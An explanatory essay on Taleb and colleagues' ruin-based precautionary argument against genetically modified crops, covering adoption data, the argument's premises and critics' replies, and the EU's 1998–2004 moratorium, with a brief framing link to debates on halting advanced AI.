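# Ruin-based precaution against genetically modified crops: its track record and its bearing on AI

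## What are GM crops, and what is ruin-based precaution?

Genetically modified (GM) crops are crops whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. Farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996 and grew them on about 216 million hectares in 2025, mostly in the Americas. Farmers in the United States and Brazil have widely adopted them, but most European Union countries grow none.

Ruin-based precaution is the rule that a society should refuse any action that might cause ruin, however small the probability and whatever the benefits. Ruin means a loss from which the whole system cannot recover, such as human extinction. The rule's best-known advocate is Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on probability and risk. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, applied it to GM crops and called for severe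 limits on them. People who distrust this reasoning now cite the record of those crops against it, including in debates about advanced artificial intelligence.

### Four ways to change a crop

Every method of crop improvement changes a plant's DNA. Conventional breeders cross two plants, usually of the same species or close relatives, and select among the offspring over several generations. Crossing mostly reshuffles genes that the crop or its relatives already carry.

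Mutation breeding creates new genetic variation by damaging DNA. Tagliabue (2016), in *The necessary "GMO" denialism and scientific consensus*, describes how technicians expose large numbers of cells, seeds or seedlings to radiation or mutagenic chemicals, sometimes by setting out lines of a crop at increasing distances from a radiation source in a field. Nearly all the plants die or grow deformed, but occasionally a survivor has a useful new trait, and breeders multiply it. They have produced thousands of varieties this way, including Creso, an Italian wheat used for spaghetti.

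"GM crop" usually means a transgenic crop, which scientists make by inserting one or a few genes, often from another species, into a plant's DNA. *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*, by de Grazia, Rada and Graff, defines an "event" as one particular insertion of DNA, the result of a single transformation. Breeders can then cross the event into many varieties. Regulators approve events one at a time, which is why codes such as MON810, the name of an event in maize, are common in the literature.

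Gene editing, the newest method, uses tools such as CRISPR to make a targeted change in the plant's own DNA, usually without leaving any foreign gene behind. EU lawmakers call such methods "new genomic techniques". Governments disagree about whether the edited plant counts as a GM crop. According to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*, the same edit can require years of environmental risk assessment in a country that applies its GM law to the method, but not elsewhere.

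Researchers disagree about whether transgenic crops form a natural class. Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, on their project page *The Precautionary Principle*, hold that transgenics belong to a "distinct risk class" and object that the label "GMO" blurs the line between them and conventionally bred plants. Tagliabue also finds the label unclear, but he concludes that transgenics are not a distinct class. Breeders can often produce the same trait, such as herbicide tolerance, without transgenesis, so he wants regulators to assess each product individually, regardless of how it was made. He does not claim that genetic engineering is always safe, and he lists both GM and conventional varieties that developers had to discard. If he is right, a clean record for Bt maize lends only limited support to a verdict on GM crops in general.

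### Bt and herbicide tolerance

Two traits account for most of the GM crops farmers grow. One is insect resistance, found in Bt crops, which are named after the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The bacterium makes proteins that kill certain insects. Scientists moved the genes for such proteins into maize and cotton, so the plants make their own insecticide and pests swallow it when they feed. MON810 maize, for example, makes a protein called Cry1Ab, which protects the plant against some moth species, chiefly two whose caterpillars bore into maize, according to the *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) from Anses, the French food-safety agency. Each protein works against a limited range of insects. Until 2003 American Bt maize targeted only the European corn borer; seed companies later added varieties against the corn rootworm and the corn earworm.

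Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller that the farmer sprays over the whole field. This is most often glyphosate, but some varieties tolerate glufosinate or dicamba. Unlike the Bt trait, herbicide tolerance does nothing by itself, so its effects on yields, costs and the surrounding land depend on how farmers spray.

Many varieties now carry both traits, and seed companies call them "stacked". American farmers adopted GM seed quickly. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, herbicide-tolerant seed covered 17 per cent of the soybean area in 1997, 68 per cent in 2001 and 96 per cent in 2025. Bt maize went from about 8 per cent of the maize area in 1997 to 87 per cent in 2025, and stacked varieties now cover 84 per cent of it. Few American farmers now plant maize, cotton or soybeans that have neither trait.

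Both traits mainly benefit the grower. A much smaller group of GM crops directly benefits the people who eat them. The most famous is Golden Rice, which makes beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A.

### How much farmers grow, and where

The United States grew the first commercial GM crop in 1994, and the large field crops followed in 1996. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 191.7 million in 2018, according to the fact sheet *Biotech Crop Highlights in 2018* (2020). AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* gives the newest count, by the data firm AgbioInvestor, as a record 216.0 million hectares in 2025, up 2.5 per cent from the year before.

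Four crops make up nearly all of the world's GM plantings. Japan's agriculture ministry (MAFF) breaks down the 2025 total by crop in *ＧＭ農作物の栽培面積の推移*, a sheet on trends in GM crop area. Soybeans covered 106 million hectares (49 per cent), maize 75 million (35 per cent), cotton 23 million (10 per cent) and canola 11 million (5 per cent). All other GM crops, including papaya and cowpea, covered about 1.7 million hectares, the same as the world total in 1996.

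A few countries also grow most of the world's GM crops. Seed World's *Adoption Record* (2025) puts the 2024 area at 75.4 million hectares in the United States, 67.9 million in Brazil and 23.8 million in Argentina. Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GM crops, calculates that these three countries and Canada had 85.2 per cent of the world total. In 2025, Brazil's area reached 70 million hectares and the American area fell slightly. China, which was late to start growing GM maize and soybeans, expanded its area by 79 per cent in a single year.

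These totals are somewhat uncertain. The International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications (ISAAA), a non-profit body that promotes the technology, counted 218.7 million hectares for 2024, as quoted by Human Progress, while AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) gives 209.8 million. This 4 per cent gap is larger than a typical recent year's growth, so figures from the two series should not be combined to show a trend. ISAAA (2026) counted 31 countries growing GM crops in 2024.

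GM crops cover far less land in the European Union. The only one farmers there may grow is MON810 maize, which the EU authorised in 1998, and nineteen member states have had it barred from some or all of their territory. Anses puts the EU total for 2024 at about 70,317 hectares, with 69,411 in Spain and 906 in Portugal. The total is roughly one three-thousandth of the world's GM area. Portugal's area fell further in 2025, to 575 hectares, according to *Relatório de Acompanhamento de 2025* (2026) by DGAV, the country's food and veterinary authority.

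Countries decide separately whether to grow GM crops and whether to import them. De Grazia and colleagues found that 74 per cent of GM crop approvals between 1992 and 2024 concerned imports, mostly for food or animal feed. ISAAA's *Global Status of Commercialized Biotech/GM Crops* (2026) counts 44 countries that have grown GM crops at some time since 1996 and another 29 that have only imported them.

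### Ordinary precaution and the ruin-based kind

The precautionary principle is the idea that people may have to act against a danger before scientists are sure whether it exists. Governments first wrote it into a global text at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

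This modest rule removes only one excuse for delay, scientific uncertainty. A government can still reject a measure it thinks too expensive for what it would achieve, because the rule calls for cost-effective measures, and the declaration also allows for what each state is capable of. The wording doesn't require a ban or oblige the maker of a new product to prove it harmless. The threshold is also fairly low, since the loss of a single wetland may be irreversible but is nowhere near ruin. Under this ordinary kind of precaution, governments still weigh costs, benefits and proportionality, but they don't wait for proof.

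Taleb and colleagues quote Principle 15, but their own principle covers a much narrower set of risks and is far stricter about them. They reserve it for harm that is systemic, meaning it spreads through a connected system instead of staying where it began, and that could end in total, irreversible ruin. When a risk meets that test, nobody may take the action without near-certainty that it is safe, the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes it, and the benefits are not considered. In a table contrasting the two approaches, they list "nuanced cost-benefit" under standard risk management and "avoid at all costs" under precaution.

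So the ruin-based version is stricter than the Rio rule in a few cases and more permissive in the rest. Taleb and colleagues say that outside ruin problems precaution is one consideration among several, and they would leave a factory's local pollution to ordinary risk management. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether a risk counts as a ruin problem. Putting it in that category effectively settles the question, and an opponent who wants to argue about benefits must first show that the risk doesn't belong there.

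### The gambler who cannot come back

Ruin is a term from probability theory and insurance. The standard illustration is a gambler who loses his whole stake and so cannot return to the game. To see why this differs from an ordinary large loss, suppose he has a coin that lands in his favour 60 per cent of the time, each win doubles the money he bets, and he bets everything on every toss.

The bet is excellent on average. Each toss gives him a 60 per cent chance of doubling his money, which multiplies his expected holdings by 1.2, so after ten tosses he can expect 1.2¹⁰, or about six times what he started with. But a single loss leaves him with nothing, and his chance of winning all ten tosses is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The average is high only because in that rare case he ends up with 1,024 times his stake. If he had bet a tenth of his money each time, he could have lost several tosses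 in a row and still recovered, because the coin favours him.

The gambler's way of betting ruins him. Later gains can make up for an ordinary loss, but after ruin there are no later gains. Extinction is the same kind of loss for a species. It also matters who is ruined. When a farmer goes bankrupt, farming continues, and Taleb and colleagues regard bets of that sort as generally a matter of personal preference. They are concerned with the ruin of society or the biosphere as a whole.

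### False alarms and misses

Any rule of precaution can lead people to act against a danger that does not exist, or to fail to act in time against one that does.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Society acts in time | Justified precaution | False alarm |
| Society does not act in time | Miss | Justified inaction |

A false alarm makes people give up benefits needlessly, while a miss lets the harm happen. Cigarettes are an example of a miss. Taleb and colleagues point out that there was a precautionary case against smoking long before the evidence was conclusive, and smokers kept dying in the meantime. With the same quality of evidence, a society that requires less proof before acting will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge both errors and warn that indiscriminate precaution can block risks worth taking. But where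 a miss would mean ruin, nobody would be left to learn from it, and they accept giving up large benefits to avoid a miss of that kind.

It is often hard to tell whether a precaution was a false alarm. If a government bans a crop and no harm follows, the ban may have prevented the harm, or there may have been none to prevent. GM crops are unusually informative because some large countries grew them for decades while others held back. Motive also matters, because a restriction meant to protect export markets or satisfy shoppers is not a false alarm about ruin, whether or not it was wise.

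### The dispute

Critics of ruin-based precaution say the alarm over GM crops was false and did harm. By ISAAA's count, which includes a field again each year it is planted, farmers planted 3.75 billion hectares of GM crops between 1996 and 2024, and ISAAA describes the result as decades of safe use. The critics say no catastrophe came, while European farmers went without a useful technology and Golden Rice waited for approval. Defenders answer that survival so far proves little about a danger of this type. Taleb and colleagues compare the inference to calling Russian roulette safe because the last pull of the trigger did no harm. The dispute bears on AI because some arguments for halting the development of advanced AI use the same reasoning, that the technology might bring humanity to ruin and so no benefit can justify the risk. If the GM record reveals a flaw in that reasoning, the AI arguments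 share it. But the record may show only that one group of crops was less dangerous than some people feared, in which case the question about AI has to be settled on facts about AI.

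## How does the ruin argument against GM crops work, and where is it attacked?

Taleb made the argument before the 2014 paper, in a July 2013 letter to Stewart Brand, co-founder of the Long Now Foundation. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops, reproduced the letter in *Expert who predicted global economic crash thinks risks from GMOs too great* (2013). Taleb wrote that modifying a crop "exports the error from the local to the global". He developed the idea with the philosopher Rupert Read, and later with the mathematician Raphael Douady and the complex-systems researchers Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. Their paper began as a general theory of decisions under the threat of ruin. The first draft did not discuss GM crops, according to *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the paper's critics.

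The argument comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. Ruin has unbounded cost, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.
2. Small risks of ruin accumulate, and anyone who keeps taking them will eventually go bust.
3. Connected systems have fat tails, meaning that one failure can spread and account for most of the total harm.
4. GM crops spread, and nobody can recall them once they have crossed with wild plants.
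5. Genetic engineering bypasses the slow, local selection that weeds out mistakes.
6. Monoculture, the growing of a single crop over large areas, multiplies the exposure.
7. Therefore whoever proposes a GM crop must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

Premises 1 to 3 are about risk in general and would apply just as well to banks or reactors. Premises 4 to 6 apply them to GM crops. Several critics accept the probability theory but reject the conclusion.

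### Infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up destruction over all the time it lasts. If h(t) is the level of harm at time t, the total is

H = ∫₀^∞ h(t) dt

The harm from a flood falls to zero within some years, so its total is finite, but the harm from extinction never falls, so its total grows without limit. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Proponents of the ruin argument take all benefits to be finite, so no benefit can outweigh that harm in a cost-benefit analysis. They add that harm rises steeply near total destruction. Losing all of humanity is much worse than ten times the loss of a tenth of it, because the survivors of a partial disaster still have a future.

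One difficulty is that the integral is infinite for any permanent harm, however small. If a dam floods one meadow forever, h(t) is tiny but never returns to zero, so the total is again infinite. Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science, asks in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) whether any permanent harm counts, however small. Taleb and his co-authors limit precaution to the complete destruction of a system or of an irreplaceable part of it. This rule excludes the meadow, but it doesn't follow from the integral. Permanent benefits would also add up to infinity, for example if a new crop ended a deficiency disease for good. In a comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's post about their paper, a reader similarly doubted that the benefits of GM crops are bounded.

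A second difficulty is that treating ruin as infinitely bad seems to forbid everything. Novella imagines a fusion experiment that would give the world cheap, clean power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. He would run it, but the rule forbids it. Refusing a technology can also risk ruin. Alan Forrester, in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* on Conjectures and Refutations, follows the physicist David Deutsch and points out that existing knowledge contains errors, any of which could destroy civilisation, and that only new knowledge can correct them. If refusing GM crops makes humanity even slightly less able to survive some future plague, then refusal also has infinite expected harm, and comparing the two infinities doesn't show which choice is better.

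Taleb and colleagues call the first of these complaints the paralysis fallacy. People who say they take risks whenever they cross the road are talking about deaths that stay separate, since one pedestrian's mistake doesn't make others step into traffic. They also treat some risks as zero for practical purposes, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. This is sensible, but it is inconsistent with the argument's arithmetic, in which an infinite harm multiplied by a chance of one in 10⁴⁰ is still infinite, just as it is for a chance of one in ten. Dismissing the smaller chance requires judging how probable ruin is, which the infinite harm was supposed to make unnecessary.

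They answer the objection that refusing GM crops is also risky by arguing that removing something from a complex system is usually safer than adding something to it, because additions have side effects that nobody can trace in advance. They call the argument that GM crops are needed to prevent famine deceitful, no different from urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. The preference for removal has some appeal as a default, but it still compares the risk of growing GM crops with the risk of refusing them, and a critic may ask for evidence about both.

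The argument does not need to treat ruin as infinitely bad. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing them all amounts to 800,000 deaths on average, which would rule out almost any crop. Novella's one-in-a-trillion chance amounts to 0.008 deaths. Counting future generations raises both numbers, perhaps enormously, but as long as the harm is finite, people can still be strict about plausible routes to ruin and relaxed about absurd ones, provided somebody estimates the probabilities.

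### How small risks add up

Suppose each exposure to a danger carries a probability p of ruin, independently of the others. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p and the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Taleb and colleagues use one in ten thousand as their example of a small risk. At that value the formula gives:

| Number of exposures (n) | Chance of ruin |
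|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

The formula corrects the mistake of accepting a risk because it is small on one occasion. The same reason will apply the next time and every time after. Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*, therefore call ruin "a statistical certainty" if people continue the ruinous action.

But the paper doesn't define an exposure, and the risk of ruin depends on what counts as one. If each growing season is one exposure, the 29 seasons from 1996 to 2024 carry a total risk of about 0.3 per cent. If each hectare is one, ruin becomes 99 per cent likely by 50,000 hectares, which is less than Spain's area of GM maize. A new insertion of DNA is probably a better unit than either, since each insertion is a new change to a plant.

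The formula also keeps p constant. Suppose instead that developers and regulators learn as they go, so that each new exposure carries 0.9 times the risk of the one before. The total can't exceed the sum of the separate risks:

p(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = p / (1 − 0.9) = 10p

If the first introduction carries a one in ten thousand risk of ruin, and the risk shrinks by a tenth with each later one, the total never exceeds 0.1 per cent, even if the introductions go on forever. Independent risks make ruin certain only when their sum is infinite or one of them is itself a certainty, so repetition alone isn't enough. The rate of decline here is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that the risk from GM crops falls this way. A company that reuses a familiar gene has presumably learned something from earlier plantings, while one that inserts an unfamiliar gene may face a risk close to the initial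 one.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Every spin of a roulette wheel is a fresh draw, but much of the uncertainty about a technology concerns a single unknown fact. Suppose there is one chance in ten thousand that transferring genes between species is ruinous by its nature, and that otherwise it is harmless. If it is ruinous, let each use set off the disaster with probability r. The chance of ruin after n uses is then

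(1/10,000) × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

which never rises above one in ten thousand, however large n becomes. Repetition adds nothing independent here, because every use depends on the same fact. Actual GM crops are probably a mixture. Another season of the same Bt protein on the same area mostly repeats an old bet, whereas a new protein in a new species is partly a new one. The authors could add that a larger area is a new bet too, since they expect harm to grow faster than scale.

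In *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the economist Jayson Lusk suggests that if each GM crop has a small chance of doing enormous good, then by the same reasoning enormous good must eventually come. The parallel fails because ruin, unlike a benefit, ends the sequence. His stronger objection, taken from the writer Stuart Hayashi, is that the argument is like an experiment without a control group. Civilisation already runs some risk of ruin every year from war, disease and crop failure. GM crops might raise or lower that risk, and a decision about them should depend on how they change it, but the accumulation formula gives eventual ruin in both cases.

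Novella's objection to accumulation is that a hundred falls from one foot don't amount to a fall from a hundred feet. Taleb and colleagues agree about falls, and describe a coffee cup that survives millions of small earthquakes a year but breaks in a single large one. They add up the chance of a large event, not the damage from small ones. Novella is therefore right about GM crops only if none of them can cause a large event, and the formula can't show whether that is true. Ronald Bailey is blunter in Reason's *GMO Alarmist Nassim Taleb Backs Out of Debate. I Refute Him Anyway* (2016). He calls it trivially true that an activity which eventually leads to ruin will eventually lead to ruin, and writes that Taleb and colleagues simply assume growing GM crops is such an activity.

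### Fat tails and the four quadrants

The authors' case that a crop could cause a large event begins with fat tails. Body weight has thin tails. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so no one person matters much to the total weight of a crowd. Wealth has fat tails, and one billionaire can own more than everybody else in the crowd together. Taleb and colleagues draw the boundary at what mathematicians call subexponential distributions. If X₁ and X₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, it is subexponential when

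P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞

When tails are fat and x is very large, the sum of two draws exceeds x almost only if one of the draws is itself gigantic, and two draws give two chances of that. With thin tails, two fairly large values can add up to more than x.

Connections between the parts of a system produce fat tails. Many small, independent shocks mostly cancel out, as the central limit theorem describes, but the theorem no longer applies when one failure sets off the next. The paper's example is the financial crash of 2008, which followed decades of calm data from banks that were becoming increasingly dependent on one another. In nature, the paper argues, oceans, deserts and mountains stop most shocks from spreading, so the planet as a whole has thin tails, apart from rare mass extinctions. Global trade and transport remove those barriers.

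They sort risks into four quadrants:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | I: safe | II: safe, but take calculated risks |
| Fat tails | III: safe, with rigorous risk management | IV: the precautionary principle applies |

The authors place small-scale nuclear power outside the fourth quadrant. An accident can do great damage, but they argue that scientists have studied the dangers thoroughly and that the damage would be far from global, so a government can use cost-benefit analysis. They would apply precaution to nuclear power on a large scale, but they consider GM crops a systemic risk even in small amounts. Tagliabue, the critic who rejects the category "GMO", found the comparison "bewildering" and thought pathogens or biological weapons would have been a better match for radioactive pollution. Taleb disclosed in the paper that the Institute of Nuclear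 Power Operations, an American industry association, had paid him to lecture on risk in 2011.

The paper says in a single sentence that vaccination may be risky but lacks systemic risk, and it extends this to antibiotics as long as their use stays limited. Presumably this is because a faulty vaccine would injure the people who received it without breeding or spreading to others. If so, the same reasoning weakens the health half of the case against GM crops. The paper calls the health risk systemic because almost everybody eats maize in some form, but doctors also give the same vaccines to billions of people. If wide use is enough to make a risk systemic, mass vaccination belongs in the fourth quadrant too. Otherwise, the health case needs some way for the harm to spread.

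The mathematician Adam Merberg attacked the paper's treatment of subexponential distributions and of fragility. *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* replies that the disputed statement concerned only very large values, and that the errors were Merberg's. The dispute matters little for agriculture, because a correct definition of a fat tail doesn't establish whether the risks from a maize field have one.

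### Can the crops spread beyond recall?

Unlike a nuclear reactor, a crop can spread through pollen and seed. Taleb and colleagues write that GM crops tend to spread uncontrollably and that once they cross with wild plants, nobody can separate the two. Trevor Charles, a biologist who reviewed the paper, asked for a citation for this claim. In their *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) answered that their main concern was the connectedness of the world's ecologies, and cited a 2013 atlas of escaped GM plants by Bauer-Panskus and colleagues. Charles had also asked what mechanism could carry harm around the globe. They described bankruptcies spreading through an economy, overloads through a power grid and infections through a population, but gave no worked example for a crop.

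In *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, Tagliabue (2015) replied that no GM plant, "or any other vegetable for that matter", can spread uncontrollably across the planet. Bailey explains that they can't because farmers have selected crops for high yield and easy harvesting, which makes them poor competitors in the wild. He accepts that their genes reach wild relatives and that the result may be a hardier weed or, occasionally, the extinction of a rare plant. But he says that conventional crops do the same and that these harms are nothing like global ruin.

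The two sides are partly describing different things. A gene can settle permanently in a wild population, as the paper warns, without the crop overrunning anything. To cause ruin, the gene would have to keep spreading through many species or regions and do great harm wherever it went. The paper gives an argument for the permanence, but not for the continued spread or the great harm.

Potatoes and tomatoes reached the Old World from the sixteenth century onwards and caused no environmental disaster. Taleb and colleagues call citing this in defence of GM crops the "potato fallacy". They say that those plants had developed through slow tinkering within a complex environment, and that a few harmless trials prove little about a rare danger anyway. Yet they told Charles that invasive species are dangerous because people carry them out of the setting in which they evolved, and that all settings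 are foreign to a GM crop. People also carried the potato out of the setting in which it evolved, so the same reasoning would have counted it as dangerous. Novella adds that invasive species, which he considers far riskier than GM crops, can devastate an ecosystem without ending it, because a new balance forms.

### Is engineering different from breeding?

The argument depends most on the contrast between engineering and breeding, since without it there would be no reason to treat a GM potato differently from any other potato. Taleb and colleagues argue that in breeding, changes are small, farmers try them locally, and a harmful variety dies out before it spreads far. Engineers, they say, make a large jump, such as moving a fish gene into a tomato, and companies then multiply the result almost at once. They compare this to big engineering projects whose planners could not foresee every condition,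 such as an air traffic control system on which planners spent between 3 and 6 billion dollars before abandoning it without changing any part of the old system.

Critics reply that conventional breeders also make large changes and test them little. Tagliabue illustrates this with two pairs of crops. Amflora, a transgenic potato, lacks a certain type of starch, and so does Super, a potato bred by mutation. Roundup Ready maize is transgenic and tolerates one herbicide, while Clearfield maize comes from mutation breeding and tolerates another. On his reading, the ruin argument implies that people should fear the first of each pair and relax about the second. Bailey cites the Food and Agriculture Organization's database, which lists over 3,200 mutant varieties from 214 plant species. More than 1,000 of them are staple crops, which farmers grow on tens of millions of hectares.

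Taleb and colleagues' best answer is a 2004 ranking by the US National Academy of Sciences, which orders breeding methods by how likely they are to produce unintended genetic effects. They point out that three of the four riskiest methods are forms of genetic engineering. The riskiest, however, is mutation breeding. They concede that mutation can be worrying at some level, but doubt that the order would hold for effects on whole organisms or ecosystems. They argue that mutation mostly changes single letters of DNA, and so leaves a plant closer to its original form than a gene from a distant species does.

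That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the ranking doesn't support a sharp line between genetic engineering and conventional breeding. One engineering method, which uses a bacterium to transfer DNA between close relatives, ranks as less likely to cause surprises than ordinary crossing of closely related species. Taleb and colleagues have also defined GM organisms in two different ways. They told Charles that a GM organism is one whose genes somebody has modified in a targeted way, which would include a gene-edited plant with one altered DNA letter. On their project page, they mean only transgenic organisms.

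Engineering also doesn't remove selection altogether. Tagliabue notes that breeders cross each inserted trait into tens or hundreds of local varieties. They can discard lines that grow badly, though such field trials would not reveal a slow ecological effect that appears only at large scale. Evolution is an imperfect filter too. Forrester points to the Black Death, which killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europe's population and involved no genetic engineering. The paper that makes the ruin argument partly answers this by arguing that diseases tend to be most dangerous just after they leave the host in which they evolved.

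### Would one crop take over?

The collapse of a monoculture is the clearest example of what ruin might look like. The paper cites the Irish potato famine, in which one disease destroyed a crop with too little variety, and Read and Burnham write of uniform "mega-monocultures" collapsing together. Scientists at the Parrott Lab, a plant-research group at the University of Georgia, describe the scenario they think the authors have in mind, in which a gene from a GM crop gets into other crops and makes them so attractive that farmers everywhere plant the same thing, and a new disease then destroys the world's food supply.

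They consider nearly every step impossible. No plant variety grows everywhere, because each needs genes suited to the local temperature, day length and soil, and adapting to these takes far more genes than any documented gene movement could carry. Most plant diseases occur only in particular conditions, and farmers can spray against an outbreak while breeders develop resistant varieties. A conventional variety could also, in theory, do whatever the GM one did. Bailey reports a 2010 survey of American seed catalogues that found more than 7,000 varieties of maize, 3,800 of soybean and 100 of cotton.

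Taleb and colleagues accept that monoculture and genetic engineering are separate, and they oppose monoculture in conventional crops too. But they claim that GM seed encourages monoculture and makes it more dangerous. The seed catalogues don't fully refute this, since thousands of varieties may carry the same inserted gene. However, a shared gene would make them fail together only if the gene itself were the weakness, and the paper again gives no example of this. The famine it uses as an illustration followed the failure of a conventional crop.

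### The carpenter and the roulette wheel

Many of these objections come from biologists, but the authors deny that biologists have special authority here. They write that nobody asks a probability theorist who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter, even though carpenters build the wheels. In their view, knowing how genes work is no substitute for understanding how small risks add up when they are repeated many times. They add that medical experts have repeatedly missed dangers, citing examples such as thalidomide and the painkiller Vioxx, whose harms appeared only after wide use.

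Gelman liked the comparison but admitted that he felt "unmoored" in the wider debate. He agreed that risks that strike everyone together should be treated differently from those that strike people separately, but he distrusted arguments that rest on the burden of proof. One of his readers found the flaw in the carpenter story, which is that judging whether a wheel is fair requires knowing how it was built. The theorist can calculate the odds at roulette only because the wheel's construction fixes the number of pockets. Similarly, judging whether GM crops could cause ruin requires knowledge of plants, soils and insects.

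David Ropeik, a risk consultant, found the general reasoning in Nassim Taleb and his colleagues' paper sound. But Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs* quotes his conclusion that the case against GM crops rests largely on speculation and a handful of mostly suspect studies, none of which points to ruin. Taleb and his colleagues think it is a mistake to demand evidence of ruin, because it would arrive too late to be useful. They compare the risk to Russian roulette, where having survived earlier rounds is no reassurance.

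Proponents of the ruin argument are right that nobody can list every way a complex system might fail. But they need to explain why their precautionary rule doesn't apply to scratching one's nose, which might in theory set off a hurricane. They answer that nature has survived trillions of disturbances of that size. The same reasoning would exempt GM crops unless they differ in kind from the changes that nature and breeders have already produced, a biological claim that critics deny.

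The authors have said what would change their minds. *Reflections on the Comments* accepts as rational any argument that a domain has thin tails or no systemic effects, and dismisses arguments that fat tails don't exist or that precaution is never right. The objections about spread, adaptation and variety are of the first kind, but the project page reports no "credible or relevant technical comment" so far.

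Premise 2 is therefore a theorem that holds under certain conditions, but the paper does not show that those conditions apply to crops. Premise 1 is mainly a value judgement, and the argument works better with a very large finite number in its place. The mathematics in premise 3 is sound, but whether agriculture is connected in the relevant way is an empirical question. Premises 4, 5 and 6 are testable biological claims.

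### What the argument predicts short of ruin

The biological premises also imply observable effects smaller than ruin. Taleb and colleagues did not offer these effects as tests, and they would not accept a failure to find them as proof of safety, but they did assert most of the underlying mechanisms as facts about GM crops.

| Prediction | Where it comes from | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
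| Uncontrolled spread | GM crops cannot be kept local or recalled | Inserted genes persist and increase in wild or feral plants that nobody sowed |
| Harm that grows with scale | Fragile systems suffer more than proportionally from larger shocks | Damage more than doubles when the planted area doubles |
| Widespread health effects | Nearly everyone eats the crops, with little prior testing in humans | Populations that eat much GM food have more of some illness than similar populations that eat little |
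| Fragile staple crops | Engineering combined with monoculture concentrates risk | Harvests fail more often, or over wider areas at once, where farmers have adopted GM seed |

Charles told the authors that nobody had ever reported harm to people from genetic modification and that feeding studies lacked a hypothesis to test. They replied with four hypotheses about what could cause harm: weedkiller residues on tolerant crops, the Bt protein inside the plant, other introduced proteins, and disturbance of the way cells regulate their genes. Tagliabue objects that syrup, oil and starch from GM maize are identical to the same products from ordinary maize, so any effect should depend on which part of the plant people eat. A reader of Gelman's blog asked what pesticide residues had to do with ruin. They have little to do with it directly, but an illness across whole populations would at least show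 that regulators can miss a harm on the scale the authors fear.

Each prediction needs a comparison with conventional crops, which also cross with wild plants, carry pesticide residues and fail in epidemics. A stray GM plant at a roadside or one bad harvest would therefore not help decide between the ruin argument and its critics' account.

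## Were Europe's restrictions based on fear of ruin?

Critics who count Europe's restrictions among the harms of ruin-based precaution assume that fear of ruin caused them. The paper Taleb and colleagues published in 2014 can't have been the cause, because the EU had stopped approving new GM crops in 1998 and passed its main GM law in 2001. But campaigners were warning of irreversible disaster well before 2014, so the dates don't rule out fear of ruin itself.

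The reasons officials gave are a better test. A restriction is ruin-based if its makers named a harm that would be both global and irreversible, and treated the mere possibility of it as enough to justify the restriction. Concerns about local wildlife, uncertain health effects, labelling, trade, the structure of farming or public trust don't meet that definition. Irreversibility alone isn't enough, because a permanent harm can stay local. The design of a rule is also evidence. An expiry date, a cost estimate or permission for one province to plant the crop while the next does not makes little sense if the fear is ruin.

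Officials sometimes hide their motives. A minister who wants to protect farmers from American competition will probably cite health, since trade law allows health measures and forbids protectionism. But hidden protectionism wouldn't support the critics' claim that the restrictions were based on fear of ruin. That claim would require ministers who feared global catastrophe but cited labelling instead, and it is hard to see why any minister would have done that.

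### The moratorium

After October 1998, the EU approved no new GM product until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a Bt sweet maize for food. People call this halt the de facto moratorium because no law imposed it. National governments had a say on each application, and enough of them withheld support to stall every one.

At a meeting of environment ministers in June 1999, Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability, meaning the tracking of GM ingredients from farm to shop. They invoked precaution, but a label does not stop a gene from spreading, and a government that feared the collapse of the biosphere would not have agreed to new authorisations in return for labelling.

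Seven other governments (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) issued a declaration closer to the ruin argument. They said they would authorise no GM product until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment. This puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as Taleb and colleagues would. However, an "adverse effect" can be far short of ruin, such as the loss of some butterflies at the edge of a field, and the seven presented their position as a stopgap while the EU revised its law. Spain let its farmers grow Bt maize throughout the moratorium.

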